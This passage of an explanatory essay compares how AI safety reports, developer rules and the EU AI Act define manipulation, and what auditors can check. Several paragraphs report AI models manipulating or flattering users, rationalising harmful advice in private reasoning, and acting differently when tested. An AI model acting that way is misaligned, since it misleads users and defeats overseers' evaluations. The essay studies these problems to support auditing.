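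The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". The report reviews research for policymakers, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. Its definition is close to the hidden-influence account, though it acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

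The two definitions give different results for two earlier examples. The woman whose friends left articles about calories where she would see them had accurate information and could think about it, so her friends probably didn't degrade her capacity to reason. But she didn't know that they had chosen the articles for her, so she lacked full awareness. The reverse is true of the recovering alcoholic whom an employee openly tempted. She knew exactly what he was doing, but he was exploiting a weakness that made it hard for her to act on her own judgment.

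Both definitions also have trouble with particular cases. "Deliberately" in Google DeepMind's definition seems to exclude the program that kept the email about Biscuit because of its click rate. "Full awareness" in the International AI Safety Report's definition would, if taken literally, include the planner who uses roadside trees to slow drivers down, since few drivers understand why the trees are there. Neither definition clearly covers the case of a parent who gives in to nagging after correctly deciding that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

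Bengio and colleagues also describe manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behavior without their full awareness "or consent". This change of wording matters because a person can consent to an influence without being fully aware of it. Suppose a woman signs up for an app that teaches her Spanish vocabulary by playing words too quietly for her to notice. She has consented to the method, but she isn't aware of each word as it plays. The Commission says a similar case is not manipulation if the system is transparent and the learner makes a free and informed choice.

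### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the section on honesty, which lists being non-manipulative separately from being non-deceptive. In that section, Anthropic reasons that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them.

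The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also includes a disclosure test much like the one Dowding and Oprea propose. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

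The requirement of accuracy and relevance closely matches Noggle's standards for emotion and attention. It would allow an assistant to tell Ruth about the ruined wiring and the months in a rented apartment, but not to frighten her with a family who drowned in another town. It would not rule out the sales-tested message, because that message has the same wording as the fitting one. The disclosure test might not rule it out either, because a model can't disclose how the insurance company's managers chose a message if nobody has given it that information.

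The test also depends on what a model is comfortable with. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models trained on users' approval often justified their harmful advice in their private reasoning instead of describing it as manipulation. Such a model might readily explain itself.

OpenAI's rules rely less on how a message works. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A separate principle covers how a model treats its own user. According to OpenAI's summary of the Model Spec, models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

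The principle about agendas is closest to the reason-tracking account, since an adviser with an agenda will push a product whether or not the customer has good reason to buy it. The principle sets no separate standard for emotion. The model may mention a frightening fact about floods to help Ruth decide, but mentioning it to sell her a policy is suspect. If the company's sales target counts as an agenda, the principle would catch the sales-tested message that Anthropic's standard for emotional appeals misses.

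The principle is weaker where no agenda is evident. A chatbot might play on users' fears only because frightening replies earned good ratings in training. The commitment about "targeted or scaled" use is also unclear in some cases. If a man asks for help with a letter to make his sister feel guilty about missing his birthday, the letter isn't scaled, but people could disagree about whether having one reader makes it targeted.

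OpenAI's stated commitments on disclosure also differ from Anthropic's test. The company promises users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behavior, and provides it mainly by publishing the Model Spec. Outsiders can use the Spec to check a model's conduct against its rules, but Ruth can't learn from it why she received a particular message.

### What an outside auditor can check

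An auditor might examine what an AI system wrote, how it affected people, what instructions it had, or what someone intended. The rules differ on which of these matter.

| Rule | Message | Effect | Instructions | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Shows the technique | Essential, though likely harm is enough | Useful evidence | Not required |
| Sunstein's right | Often enough for a listed practice | Helps in choosing what to list | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
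| Google DeepMind | Evaluators count manipulative cues | Measured separately | Compared across test conditions | In the definition, but not measured |
| International AI Safety Report | Seldom enough | Depends on what the target understood | Can reveal a hidden goal | Some goal is required |
| Anthropic | Shows whether an emotional appeal is accurate and relevant | Not required | Can reveal what the model left unsaid | Matters for the disclosure test |
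| OpenAI | May show one-sidedness | Not required | Can reveal an agenda | Matters if the agenda is the model's own |

Messages are usually the easiest evidence to collect. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of how well 16 models from six developers followed their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, but the audit shows that outsiders can test a company's promises without its internal records.

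Such an audit depends on sound judgments about what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues point out that monitoring a model for manipulation requires a definition of it as well as access to what the model writes. In several of the experiments on persuasive chatbots, evaluators disagreed about which tactics a reply contained. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that stops its bad behavior during evaluations.

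Effects are harder to establish, because an auditor has to find out what people would have decided otherwise. The AI Act makes this easier by accepting a likely effect, usually on an average member of the group the system targets. The average-member test doesn't work when every customer gets a different message, so the Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals instead. An authority investigating the message to Lena could ask how it was likely to affect someone with her file, even though most savers would find the message strange but easy to ignore.

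An auditor can learn things from a system's instructions that its messages don't show. The program kept the email about Biscuit because of the rule "keep whichever email gets the most clicks", which anyone with access to the program can read. But a model that learned to flatter people from the ratings they gave it may have no instruction to do this, so an auditor would also need to know what its developer rewarded in training.

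Intention is the hardest to check, but most of these rules don't require proving it. An auditor can look for it in emails between managers or in the reasoning a model writes before it replies, though that reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. In the hospital's case, the transcripts would contain only accurate survival rates. The managers' instruction, and their figures on how many more patients agree when they hear the survival rate instead of the death rate, would explain why the death rate never appears.
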